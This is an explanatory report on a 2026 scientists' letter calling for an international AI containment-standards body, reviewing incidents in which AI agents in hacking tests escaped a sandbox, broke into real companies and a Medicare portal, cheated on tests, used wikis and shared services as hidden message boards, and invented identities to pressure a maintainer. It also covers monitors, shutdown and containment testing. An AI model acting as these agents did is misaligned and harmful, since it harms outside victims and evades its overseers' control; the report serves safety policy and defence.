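# The October 2026 proposal for an international AI containment-standards body and public incident registry

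## What happened in 2026 that led scientists to ask for a new body?

On 13 October 2026, 420 scientists published an open letter asking for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, and to keep a record of containment failures. Containment means the technical and organisational measures that limit what a model can reach and do. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the neural-network methods behind today's AI. The letter followed three months of disclosures in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that one of its models had broken into an outside organisation's computers during testing.

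### How developers test hacking ability

A cyber-capable model is one that can find weaknesses in computer systems and exploit them. The letter sets no threshold for how skilled a model must be to count. A company can use this skill to find and repair holes in its own software, but a criminal can use it to break in, so developers measure it before they release a model. They often use an exercise called capture the flag, in which a tester builds a simulated company network, hides a piece of information in it (the flag) and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. The model works as an agent, meaning that it runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next step without a person approving each one.

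These exercises normally take place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which a model can reach other systems only where the tester allows it. OpenAI's sandbox let models download software through an intermediary service that was itself connected to the internet. An air gap is stricter because the machine has no connection of any kind to any outside network. Experts cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* counted air-gapped testing among the basic precautions that could have stopped this year's breaches or given early warning of them. But a model without internet access cannot download the tools a human attacker would use, so testers learn less about what it could do in the world.

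Developers also weaken a model's safeguards for these tests. Public versions include classifiers, which are filters that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block work such as writing malicious software. Testing with the filters on would mostly measure the filters, and developers need to know what the model can do without them to decide how strong they should be. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that hacking tests are unusually likely to go wrong, because they favour persistence and ingenuity in getting round obstacles and because testers run them many thousands of times.

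Testers had some warning that models would overstep their limits. In July, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, reported that every model it examined had tried to cheat in at least some hacking tests by taking a step that was outside the exercise or explicitly forbidden. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs.

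### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026, it announced that an intruder had accessed some of its internal datasets and several of its services' credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent system, though the company did not yet know whose system it was.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified the intruder as a combination of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. They had been working on ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. The models had no direct internet access, but they broke out of their sandbox and got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the intermediary service. They then went into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Along the way, they also used four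 accounts on four other services.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs were leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service by 12 May and had reached the internet without permission by 26 May. A team inside OpenAI saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of that service in early July did not know that agents had used it as a message board. Staff repaired the service and restarted the hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again. They entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and widened their access over the next two days. An alarm inside OpenAI went off on 19 July, and staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

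OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run that software on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI also found afterwards that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software. Without them, the tests relied on the sandbox alone to contain the models.

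Accounts differ slightly on who noticed first. In its first post, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. Michael Dalton, a security engineer at the company, later told a conference that staff had not realised the models were out a second time until Hugging Face spoke, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The dates favour Dalton's version, since OpenAI raised the alarm three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

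### Anthropic, AISI and Meta

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. On 23 and 24 July it found three break-ins, the earliest dating from April. Anthropic began telling the victims on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two victims it initially managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

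Claude did not break out in any of the three. Irregular, an outside company that ran the test environment, had left it connected to the internet, while Anthropic's instructions told the model that it had no connection. What the models did next varied:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It carried on after recognising that the system was real.
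- Claude Mythos 5 published booby-trapped software in a public code library. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so before the library removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model went on into that company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

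AISI published a case of its own on 4 August, in which it had deliberately given the models internet access. It wanted to see what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, so it also switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The human maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. No agent tried to leave the sandbox. On 28 July, AISI's security team spotted unusual traffic through general monitoring and shut the tests down within about an hour. AISI had no monitoring built specifically for the test.

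OpenAI (2026) wrote about AISI's case the same day, one day after the institute told the company about it, and disclosed another. Irregular had told OpenAI on 29 July that one of its models had broken into a real website, again because of an unintended connection and a coincidence of names. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had entered a company's systems and altered them. According to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026), Meta confirmed the hack on 5 August and attributed it to an error by its testing partner, Irregular.

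Calling this an "error" may be too simple. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites a source who said that the environment had internet access to make it realistic, and that the companies had never fully agreed on how such tests should run. If the source is right, each side assumed that the other had set the limits. Anthropic itself described both a misunderstanding and a misconfiguration.

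People drew different lessons from these incidents. Security specialists quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* saw preventable mistakes in how people had built the test environments. The Center for AI Safety, in *AISN #78*, took the attack on Hugging Face as a demonstration of misalignment, meaning that the models' behaviour did not match what their developers intended. The newsletter also said Anthropic's models had escaped, although their environment was already open. On 30 July Anthropic judged its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by 31 August it was naming two alignment problems alongside the security lapse, one of them a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later view seems better, because the open connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company but not why it continued after it knew the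 company was real.

### September and October

Later disclosures came more slowly, and several did not involve hacking tests. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wikis, websites that any visitor can edit, as message boards while cheating on other tests. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* says the statement followed a Reuters report about a German site. Four outside researchers had documented the agents' messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. Three of the researchers soon reported that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public code library, in May. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of such cases, called the attack undisclosed.

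On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, during another Irregular test with an unintended internet connection. According to Google, the model stopped each time it found that the company was real. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying that it had notified all the relevant labs in late July. Google had therefore known for about seven weeks, and it confirmed the break-ins only when The Wall Street Journal had the story.

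The incident with the longest documented trail involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had logged the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

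Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 23 September, saying that no one was believed to have lost personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026).

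In early October the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, searched its own sites and found edits by OpenAI agents, along with failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool. On 9 October Anthropic described further unwanted activity by its agents without naming the websites. Willison noted that two sources had told The New York Times that the agents had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. The scientists' letter appeared four days later.

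### Who knew, and who told

The table sets out the main cases. Where a delay is approximate, the organisations have published only a month or part of one.

| Case | How the model reached outside systems | Who noticed first | Time until the developer knew | Further time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Broke out of its sandbox | Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day (the intrusion itself was public 4 days before OpenAI knew its models were responsible) |
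| Anthropic, three organisations | Connection left open by mistake | Anthropic, in a review | About 3 months for the earliest | 6 days |
| AISI, people and projects online | Internet access given on purpose | AISI's security team | AISI: 3 days; OpenAI: 9 days | 7 days after AISI knew |
| OpenAI, a real website | Connection left open by mistake | Irregular | Test date not given; told on 29 July | 6 days |
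| Meta, one company | Connection left open by mistake | Irregular, it appears | Test date not given; told in late July, by Irregular's account | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Google, three companies | Connection left open by mistake | Irregular, it appears | 2 to 3 months | About 7 weeks |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Research task, not a hacking test | OpenAI, in a review | Up to 8 weeks | At least 6 weeks |

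The public learned of each of these cases because somebody chose to speak. Hugging Face spoke as a victim, AISI as a tester and Anthropic as a developer. A journalist revealed the Meta and Google cases, and researchers with no connection to the company revealed the wiki and RubyGems cases. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in September that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like the wiki incident.

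OpenAI's disclosure helped uncover break-ins, some of them months old, by models from four developers. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published, and Irregular warned OpenAI and the other labs within days of Anthropic's call. This is probably the summer's best evidence for a shared record. But Anthropic and Irregular were both unaware of the open connection until late July, and no registry could have warned Google in May about something nobody had noticed in April. By contrast, people at OpenAI did see signs in late May, but the information did not spread even within the company.

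Developers also differed on which incidents to disclose. Google did not think its three cases warranted public disclosure, because its model had not harmed the companies and had ended each intrusion once it found that the target was real. Anthropic did publish a case in which its research model had also stopped on its own, though in the same post as two worse cases.

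## What does the letter ask for, and what does it leave open?

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) consists of two paragraphs of argument, three recommendations and a list of signatories. It begins with the summer's break-ins, which can be read as evidence for the importance of alignment or as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that better sandboxes and procedures would have prevented. The signatories see some merit in both readings, so they ask for better alignment and stronger containment. Without immediate changes, they expect more such incidents, with far more damage to critical infrastructure.

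### An air gap to begin with

The letter's first recommendation is that organisations "developing, deploying, and testing" cyber-capable models immediately adopt "high-assurance" containment and "initially default to airgapping" these models. In security engineering, "high-assurance" means there is strong evidence that the containment will hold. Any company could start on this without waiting for a new institution.

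The word "default" leaves room for exceptions, but the scientists do not say who may grant one or on what grounds. "Initially" means the air gap is temporary, but they give no date or test for ending it.

"Deploying" is harder to interpret. People mostly use the leading models over the internet, so a literal air gap would take those models away from the public. The scientists probably do not mean that, since they also discuss what a containment system should permit "all internet-connected AI models" to do, which assumes some models stay connected. Either the exceptions are broad or "cyber-capable" covers fewer models than it seems to. The letter gives no threshold, so a developer could adopt either reading in good faith.

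### Standards for reconnecting

The proposed body would standardise best practices for alignment and for containment that, "unlike airgapping", allows a model more access outside its sandbox, such as an internet connection. In effect, its standards would describe the conditions under which an organisation could connect a model that started out disconnected.

The letter does set out a principle for such standards, which is that what a containment system lets a connected model do should depend on how well people can predict that the model's actions will not cause a security failure. The signatories consider that ability limited at present. A developer with little idea what a model would do with an open connection might, for example, test it online by letting it read a few approved sites and nothing else. Better evidence about the model's behaviour would justify wider access. Alignment and containment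 are therefore partial substitutes, which helps explain why the scientists put both in the body's remit.

Setting standards for alignment is much more ambitious than setting them for containment. A containment standard covers the equipment and procedures around a model, but an alignment standard would have to cover how developers train the model, or how they show that the training worked. The scientists do not explain how a standards body would do this.

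### Reports of failures

The body would also "record and track containment failures". The signatories write that organisations "should" adopt containment, but that security incidents involving a containment failure "must" be reported to the body and eventually to the public. Their reasons are learning and accountability. They describe future incidents as cases in which somebody struck the wrong balance between a model's freedom and its predictability. The body would learn from reports of those cases where its standards were too loose.

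Both the standards and the reporting depend on an institution that does not exist. Until somebody founds it, developers have nowhere to send reports and no agreed process for reconnecting air-gapped models, and the letter proposes no interim arrangement for either. A company that disconnected its models tomorrow would have to decide alone when to reconnect them. Developers and their contractors were already making such decisions on their own when the summer's incidents happened.

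### What the press added

Much of the vocabulary used to describe the proposal comes from news coverage. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes a body that would set "industry-wide" containment standards and keep a "registry" of "significant" security incidents, but the letter contains none of these descriptions.

Calling the record a "registry" is harmless. "Industry-wide" is a little too narrow, because the recommendations cover any organisation that tests cyber-capable models, including government bodies such as AISI. "Significant" changes the meaning most because it adds a severity threshold, and Google could have argued that its three break-ins fell below it. The Canadian technology site BetaKit was more accurate in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026), which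 reported that the recommendation covers every security incident involving a containment failure.

The letter gives the body no power to inspect a laboratory, license a model, fine a company or order a shutdown. A standards organisation that also kept an incident registry would satisfy the text. Some news coverage suggests a more powerful body. BetaKit's headline uses the word "regulator", and The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026) describes a "regulatory body". The news site bdnews24 used "enforce" in its headline for Reuters' report, although in the report's text the body only establishes standards. In Spanish, CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* describes the body as supervising how AI systems operate.

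Some reports also attribute arguments to the scientists that the letter does not make. Reuters says they called for "independent oversight" and found voluntary commitments insufficient, and The News International adds that they referred to commitments by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many signatories may well hold these views, but the letter mentions no companies or commitments, and it mentions governments only as parties to consult.

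The scientists want agreed practices for connecting air-gapped models to the internet when people can only partly predict the models' behaviour. This is a lower bar than proof of safety, and a more realistic one. Press coverage also added a requirement for proof that the scientists did not set. Landymore (2026), in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, wrote that models should stay offline until they are "proven safe", and dpa-AFX used nearly the same words in the headline *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet Until They Are Proven Safe* (2026).

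Reuters and BetaKit describe the letter's proposed standards as covering containment, but omit alignment. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) also omits alignment, though its summary is otherwise close to the letter's text.

### The unanswered questions

The scientists want governments and experts consulted before anyone sets up the body, and they leave a lot for that consultation to settle. Some of that is to be expected, since an open letter that 420 people will sign cannot be as detailed as a draft treaty.

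| Matter | What the letter contains | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | "An international body" | A treaty organisation, a standards association, a network of existing institutes or something else |
| Founders and members | Consultation with governments and with AI and security experts | Who founds it, and whether states, companies or individual experts belong to it |
| Funding | Nothing | Who pays, and whether the companies that file reports may contribute |
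| Duty to report | Incidents "must" reach the body | Who imposes the duty, on whom, and with what penalty |
| Thresholds | "Cyber-capable" and "containment failure", without definitions | How skilled a model has to be, and how serious an event |
| Deadline for reporting | Nothing | Hours, days or months |
| Publication | "Eventually" | The length of the delay, who decides, and what the body may withhold |
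| Open-weight models | Nothing | Who contains and reports on a model that anyone can download |

The duty to report is probably the most serious gap. An international body cannot by itself require a company in California to report anything. National laws could, as could a treaty that governments then write into law, or contracts in which companies accept the duty in return for something they want. The scientists choose none of these, and they write "establish an international body" without saying who should establish it.

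Timing matters almost as much, given what happened over the summer. The word "eventually" could cover Google's weeks of silence or a delay of several years. The letter also sets no reporting deadline, so an organisation could technically comply while other developers kept running tests with the same fault.

The scheme is poorly suited to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can run a copy. A developer can air-gap such a model before release but cannot control the copies afterwards, and may never learn what they do. The recommendations could still apply to a company that downloads and deploys one, but not to a private individual who does the same, because they cover only organisations.

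### Who signed

The signatories come from 34 countries, according to Reuters. They signed as individual scientists, and most list a university or research institute. A large share work on computer security, including Dan Boneh of Stanford, David Basin of ETH Zurich, Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon and Ron Deibert of the Citizen Lab in Toronto, which investigates digital surveillance. The AI researchers include Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University and, according to CNN Chile, Stuart Russell. At least one signatory, Haixin Duan of Tsinghua University, works in China.

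About one in six of the letter's signatories is Canadian, and some are close to the Canadian government. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) names Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, who co-lead the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and Gillian Hadfield, a member of the prime minister's new AI advisory council.

David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter and says he helped draft it, told BetaKit that the scientists were worried by models breaking containment during tests and wrote the letter after talking to people in both the AI and security communities. That would explain why the letter takes care to credit both readings of the incidents.

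The security researchers may be the more informative half of the signatories. Hinton and Bengio have signed many warnings about AI, so their signatures here are weak evidence that anything has changed. People who study how sandboxes fail are better placed to judge whether the summer's precautions met their field's ordinary standards, and the letter they signed calls the incidents preventable.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to Reuters, he has argued that the recent incidents are mainly engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk. His position partly agrees with the letter, because the signatories accept engineering failures as half of the explanation and make no claim about existential risk.

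### Earlier appeals

Scientists had asked for an international AI body before. In September 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Bengio, met in Venice as the International Dialogues on AI Safety and called for a body that would bring together national AI safety authorities. It would ensure that states adopted a minimum set of precautions, including model registration and "tripwires", agreed warning signs that would trigger action. The group also called for incident reporting. The Venice statement covered catastrophic risks from advanced AI in general, while the 2026 letter deals with one ability and one kind of failure. But the Venice statement is clearer about membership, because it gives states' own authorities the central role.

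In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement signed by Hinton, Bengio and a range of politicians, entrepreneurs and artists, as SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reported. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, usually defined as AI far beyond human ability. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* (2026) quotes its two conditions for lifting the ban: broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support. The 2026 letter concerns models that already exist and the networks they can reach, and doesn't ask anyone to stop building. Unlike the earlier statement, it gives no conditions for ending the restriction it proposes, the air gap, and leaves the proposed body to write them.

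The closest in date is a letter on cyber defence that OpenAI and more than 100 other companies and organisations published on 27 August 2026. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Visa and Mastercard signed it, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warns that AI-enabled attacks will become far more common within months and put hospitals and water plants at risk. The signatories want governments to pay for cyber defence and share threat intelligence. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), they also want leading AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents.

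The companies and the scientists both fear for critical infrastructure, but their letters conflict on access to strong models. The companies want more defenders to have them quickly. Under the scientists' default, a hospital deploying a cyber-capable model to protect its live network would start with the model behind an air gap, where it could not monitor that network. An exception for defenders would resolve the conflict, but nobody has yet been given the job of writing one.

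## What would a containment standard have to specify?

The scientists left the proposed standards body, which does not exist yet, to set the conditions for reconnecting a model. Whoever writes those conditions can start from the voluntary guidance on developing or testing advanced AI models safely that government agencies in Britain, the United States and Australia each published between 12 October and 12 November 2026.

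The US contribution is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the US standards agency NIST, wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Since September 2026, the US government has used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not specifically AI beyond human ability. The first seven of the document's ten practices deal with preventing, detecting, stopping and recovering from incidents.

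*Securing AI testing environments* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, deals only with tests. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published a day before the scientists' letter, lists the practices AISI considers most urgent and explains how it will work with developers on them.

### From good practice to a standard

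Advice becomes a standard when it has a defined scope, testable requirements, and a way to check compliance. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to limit an agent's network access with a strict allowlist "where possible". An allowlist names the addresses an agent may contact, and the network blocks all others. The advice is sound, but an assessor could not fail a company on it, because the company could always reply that a strict list was not possible.

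A standard would have to specify when a looser list of allowed addresses is acceptable and who may approve one. It would also need a test, such as confirming that an attempt to reach an unlisted address from inside the sandbox fails. The company itself, an outside auditor or a government inspector could run the test. The US agencies advise organisations to work with independent external auditors and evaluators, but this advice is not binding.

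Scope is where the three documents differ most:

- The US practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate "highly capable" agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that they are meant especially for models that are not yet released or that have reduced safeguards.
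- The Australian guidance covers tests of hacking ability and tests of AI for use in cyber defence. It excludes production environments, where agents do real work, and the directorate deals with those in a separate publication.
- AISI is concerned with the whole of development at the leading companies, because it sees risks emerging earlier, while developers are still building a model.

The scientists' letter is broader than any of these, since it covers development, testing and deployment alike.

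The Australians have the most useful way of deciding which tests need strict containment. They focus on tests in which a model can run code or has access to tools, credentials or networks, and on tests in which somebody has weakened its safeguards. An assessor can check those facts without measuring how skilled the model is. The letter's term, "cyber-capable", does require that measurement. AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks leading models can complete alone was doubling every few months, so any fixed score would soon be out of date. But access is too broad a criterion outside hacking tests, because ordinary programming assistants also run code. A standard for all organisations would probably need both a minimum level of skill and a list of risky kinds of access.

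AISI wants to establish best practice with developers rather than impose requirements on them, and that practice could later inform formal technical standards. Starting with best practice makes sense while methods are changing this fast, and the US agencies likewise expect new technical solutions to keep altering the details. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists as future work an update to the agency's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents and new resources for model developers. Until formal standards exist, each developer decides how much of the guidance to follow.

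### Network access and permissions

The US agencies advise sending any network traffic an agent needs through a monitored gateway. OpenAI's tests used a roughly similar intermediary, and its models got online by exploiting a flaw in it. A standard would therefore have to cover the gateway as well as the sandbox, including who maintains the gateway and how much it can do. The agencies also tell organisations to design their controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", which companies have rarely had to assume about software on their own networks.

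Agents can also communicate with one another. NIST and its partners recommend that operators confine this communication to intended channels and discard infrastructure after a single use, so that one agent cannot leave anything behind for the next. Both measures apply to the shared service that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. The agencies also ask organisations to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring.

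None of this helps if people are wrong about the connection, as Anthropic was about the environment that Irregular ran for it. A standard could require that the connection be checked from inside the sandbox before every run. It could also require any developer that hires a testing company to agree with that company in writing on which of them is responsible for the check.

Permissions determine what an agent can do within the systems it reaches. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends threat modelling, which means working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It then advises limiting permissions and using short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. A credential's expiry time is easy to specify in a standard and to check. The US rule of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the access its task requires, is harder to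 assess because people can disagree about what a task requires.

Limiting an agent's access to information is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described running an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A list of permitted files and systems would not necessarily catch the traces that made these inferences possible.

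The US agencies also want agents to receive clear instructions about a task's scope and limits, while the Australians warn against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software made OpenAI's model far less likely to attack infrastructure, but even a rare event will happen if testers run a model often enough. A standard should therefore require clear instructions but not accept them in place of a technical barrier.

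### Monitoring and shutdown

The third and fourth US practices are to monitor for unexpected activity and to validate and secure the monitors. AISI discovered its own incident through network monitoring, which looks for unusual traffic. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers also commonly have one AI model review another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. This kind of monitor can in principle stop an agent before it acts, whereas network monitoring can detect only what the agent has already begun to do.

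The simplest requirement would be that every high-risk run must have a working monitor. This rule would have exposed OpenAI's failure to check its models' reasoning during the hacking tests. An auditor could verify compliance by comparing a list of runs with the monitoring logs.

How well a monitor works is much harder to specify. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. An assessor could plant examples of misbehaviour and count how many the monitor catches. An AISI team stress-tests leading companies' internal monitors. But a good score might not last, because AISI's tests of unreleased models indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A standard would have to make companies repeat the test for each new model.

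For shutdown, the US agencies recommend a written policy that sets responses to defined scenarios, infrastructure that enforces the policy automatically, and a way to block or terminate an agent quickly. The Australians add that organisations should test their emergency procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems. Neither recommendation sets a time limit, which a standard would need.

The time limit should probably start at an agent's first unauthorised action. AISI acted quickly once it noticed its incident, but the agents' activity had begun three days earlier. Even an hour can be too long, as the spread of the booby-trapped software from Anthropic's test showed. Automatic enforcement would be quicker than waiting for a person, but it would also stop some harmless runs. A company that finds these interruptions expensive has a reason to make the trigger less sensitive, so an assessor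 would need to see the trigger settings as well as the shutdown switch.

The fifth practice, collecting and keeping evidence, conflicts slightly with the advice to use disposable infrastructure. If the operator deletes a machine after each run, the record of what happened on it must already be stored elsewhere, out of the agent's reach. A standard would also have to specify how long to keep records. Anthropic found break-ins from as far back as April because it still had the logs in July.

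### Testing the sandbox and restarting after a failure

NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to attack their own controls before relying on them, using both people and AI systems. They would limit the AI systems to cases where an action outside the exercise could not harm critical systems. This restriction is sensible, but it prevents testers from using what may be their most capable attacker on the controls around the most important systems. The agencies list AI red-teaming of critical systems as an area for future work.

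A standards body could build on existing methods for testing containment. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which it calls the first benchmark to systematically assess whether AI agents can break out of their sandboxes. In July, AISI described using leading models to search its own research platform for configuration errors.

Passing a containment test shows only that a particular model, with a particular amount of computing power, did not escape the sandbox. AISI has found that standard evaluations cap the computing power an agent can use, and that raising the cap changes the ability they measure. A certificate should therefore state which model attacked the sandbox and how much computing power it had, and should expire when a more capable model arrives.

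The seventh US practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. OpenAI's restart in July shows why this should be a separate requirement. The repair dealt with an outage, and the agents were soon online again.

AISI handled its own restart more cautiously. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and committed to three changes before resuming them. It tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, and AISI resumed most of its testing about two months after the incident.

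This is a reasonable model for a standard, with one weakness. AISI had help from another agency, but it chose its own conditions and announced that it had met them. A commercial developer losing money during a pause would be under more pressure to declare itself ready. A standard would reduce that problem if it required someone outside the team that ran the failed test to approve the restart.

### Does an air gap work as the default?

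An air gap replaces much of this with one requirement that is easy to understand. It would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. It would also have protected the companies that models reached through Irregular's open connection, but only if somebody had checked that the tests were offline.

For testers, the main drawback of strict containment is that an offline test can understate what a model could do. AISI gave its agents internet access to avoid this problem. If developers set the strength of their safeguards by the offline result, they could release a model with too little protection, and the strict containment would have made the public less safe.

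Testers can recover some of that accuracy by copying software libraries and reference material onto the disconnected network in advance. But they have to guess what the model will try to use, and a copied website does not respond as a live one does. AISI's own solution was to control internet access more tightly. That suits an institute whose job is to measure what attackers could do, but many other tests do not need a live connection.

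The default is much harder to defend for deployment. AISI's primer describes agents that browse the internet and use other tools, and lists critical national infrastructure and financial services among the settings where organisations may use them. An agent that books travel cannot do its job behind an air gap. Even behind an air gap, an agent in a power company's control network could shut something down, and people may carry the code it writes to other machines and run it there.

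Open-weight models further limit the benefit of air-gapping. In 2026 AISI found that two of the leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Air-gapping the strongest models would therefore give defenders some months to repair their systems before anyone could download a similarly capable model.

The letter's default is right for unreleased models and for any test with the safeguards off, because few people depend on the connection and a mistake can do a lot of harm. A tester who wants a connection should have to give a written reason and meet the requirements on allowlists, monitoring and shutdown. For products that people already use online, a better starting point would be limited permissions and a short list of permitted actions, which the letter's text allows.

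### What "high-assurance" could mean

The letter calls for "high-assurance" containment immediately, before any standards body has specified what evidence would demonstrate it. An air gap is fairly simple to verify because an inspector can check the machine and its surroundings for connections. A connected model is harder to verify because its containment depends on software that may have undiscovered flaws and on a monitor that may miss things.

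Other industries often deal with such uncertainty through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI says this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but acknowledges that it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

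The developer of a cyber-capable model cannot use one of the easier safety arguments, which is that the model lacks the ability to carry out cyberattacks. AISI published a template for that argument in 2024. The developer has to show instead that the containment will hold or that the model will not try to get past it.

A developer can report how often a model escaped in tests, but nobody can yet reliably turn that into the probability that a more capable model will escape next year. A standards body could instead define "high-assurance" by the evidence it requires: a physical or software check of every connection, an attack on the sandbox by an independent team with a stated budget, a measured detection rate for the monitor, and a timed shutdown drill. Two assessors could then reach the same verdict about the same laboratory, but they still wouldn't know how likely a failure was, and the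 standard should say so.

### Engineering failures or misaligned models?

The standard's other requirements depend on why the incidents happened. Yann LeCun thinks they were mainly engineering failures, according to the Reuters article *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, and much of the evidence supports him. In four of the seven main cases this year, a model reached outside systems because somebody left a connection open by mistake. Better engineering could also have stopped OpenAI's models from leaving their sandbox, and tighter limits could have stopped AISI's agents from acting against real people.

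Someone who shares LeCun's doubts about existential risk could still agree with *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* that sandboxes and alignment both need work, because poor alignment can cause harm without threatening humanity's survival.

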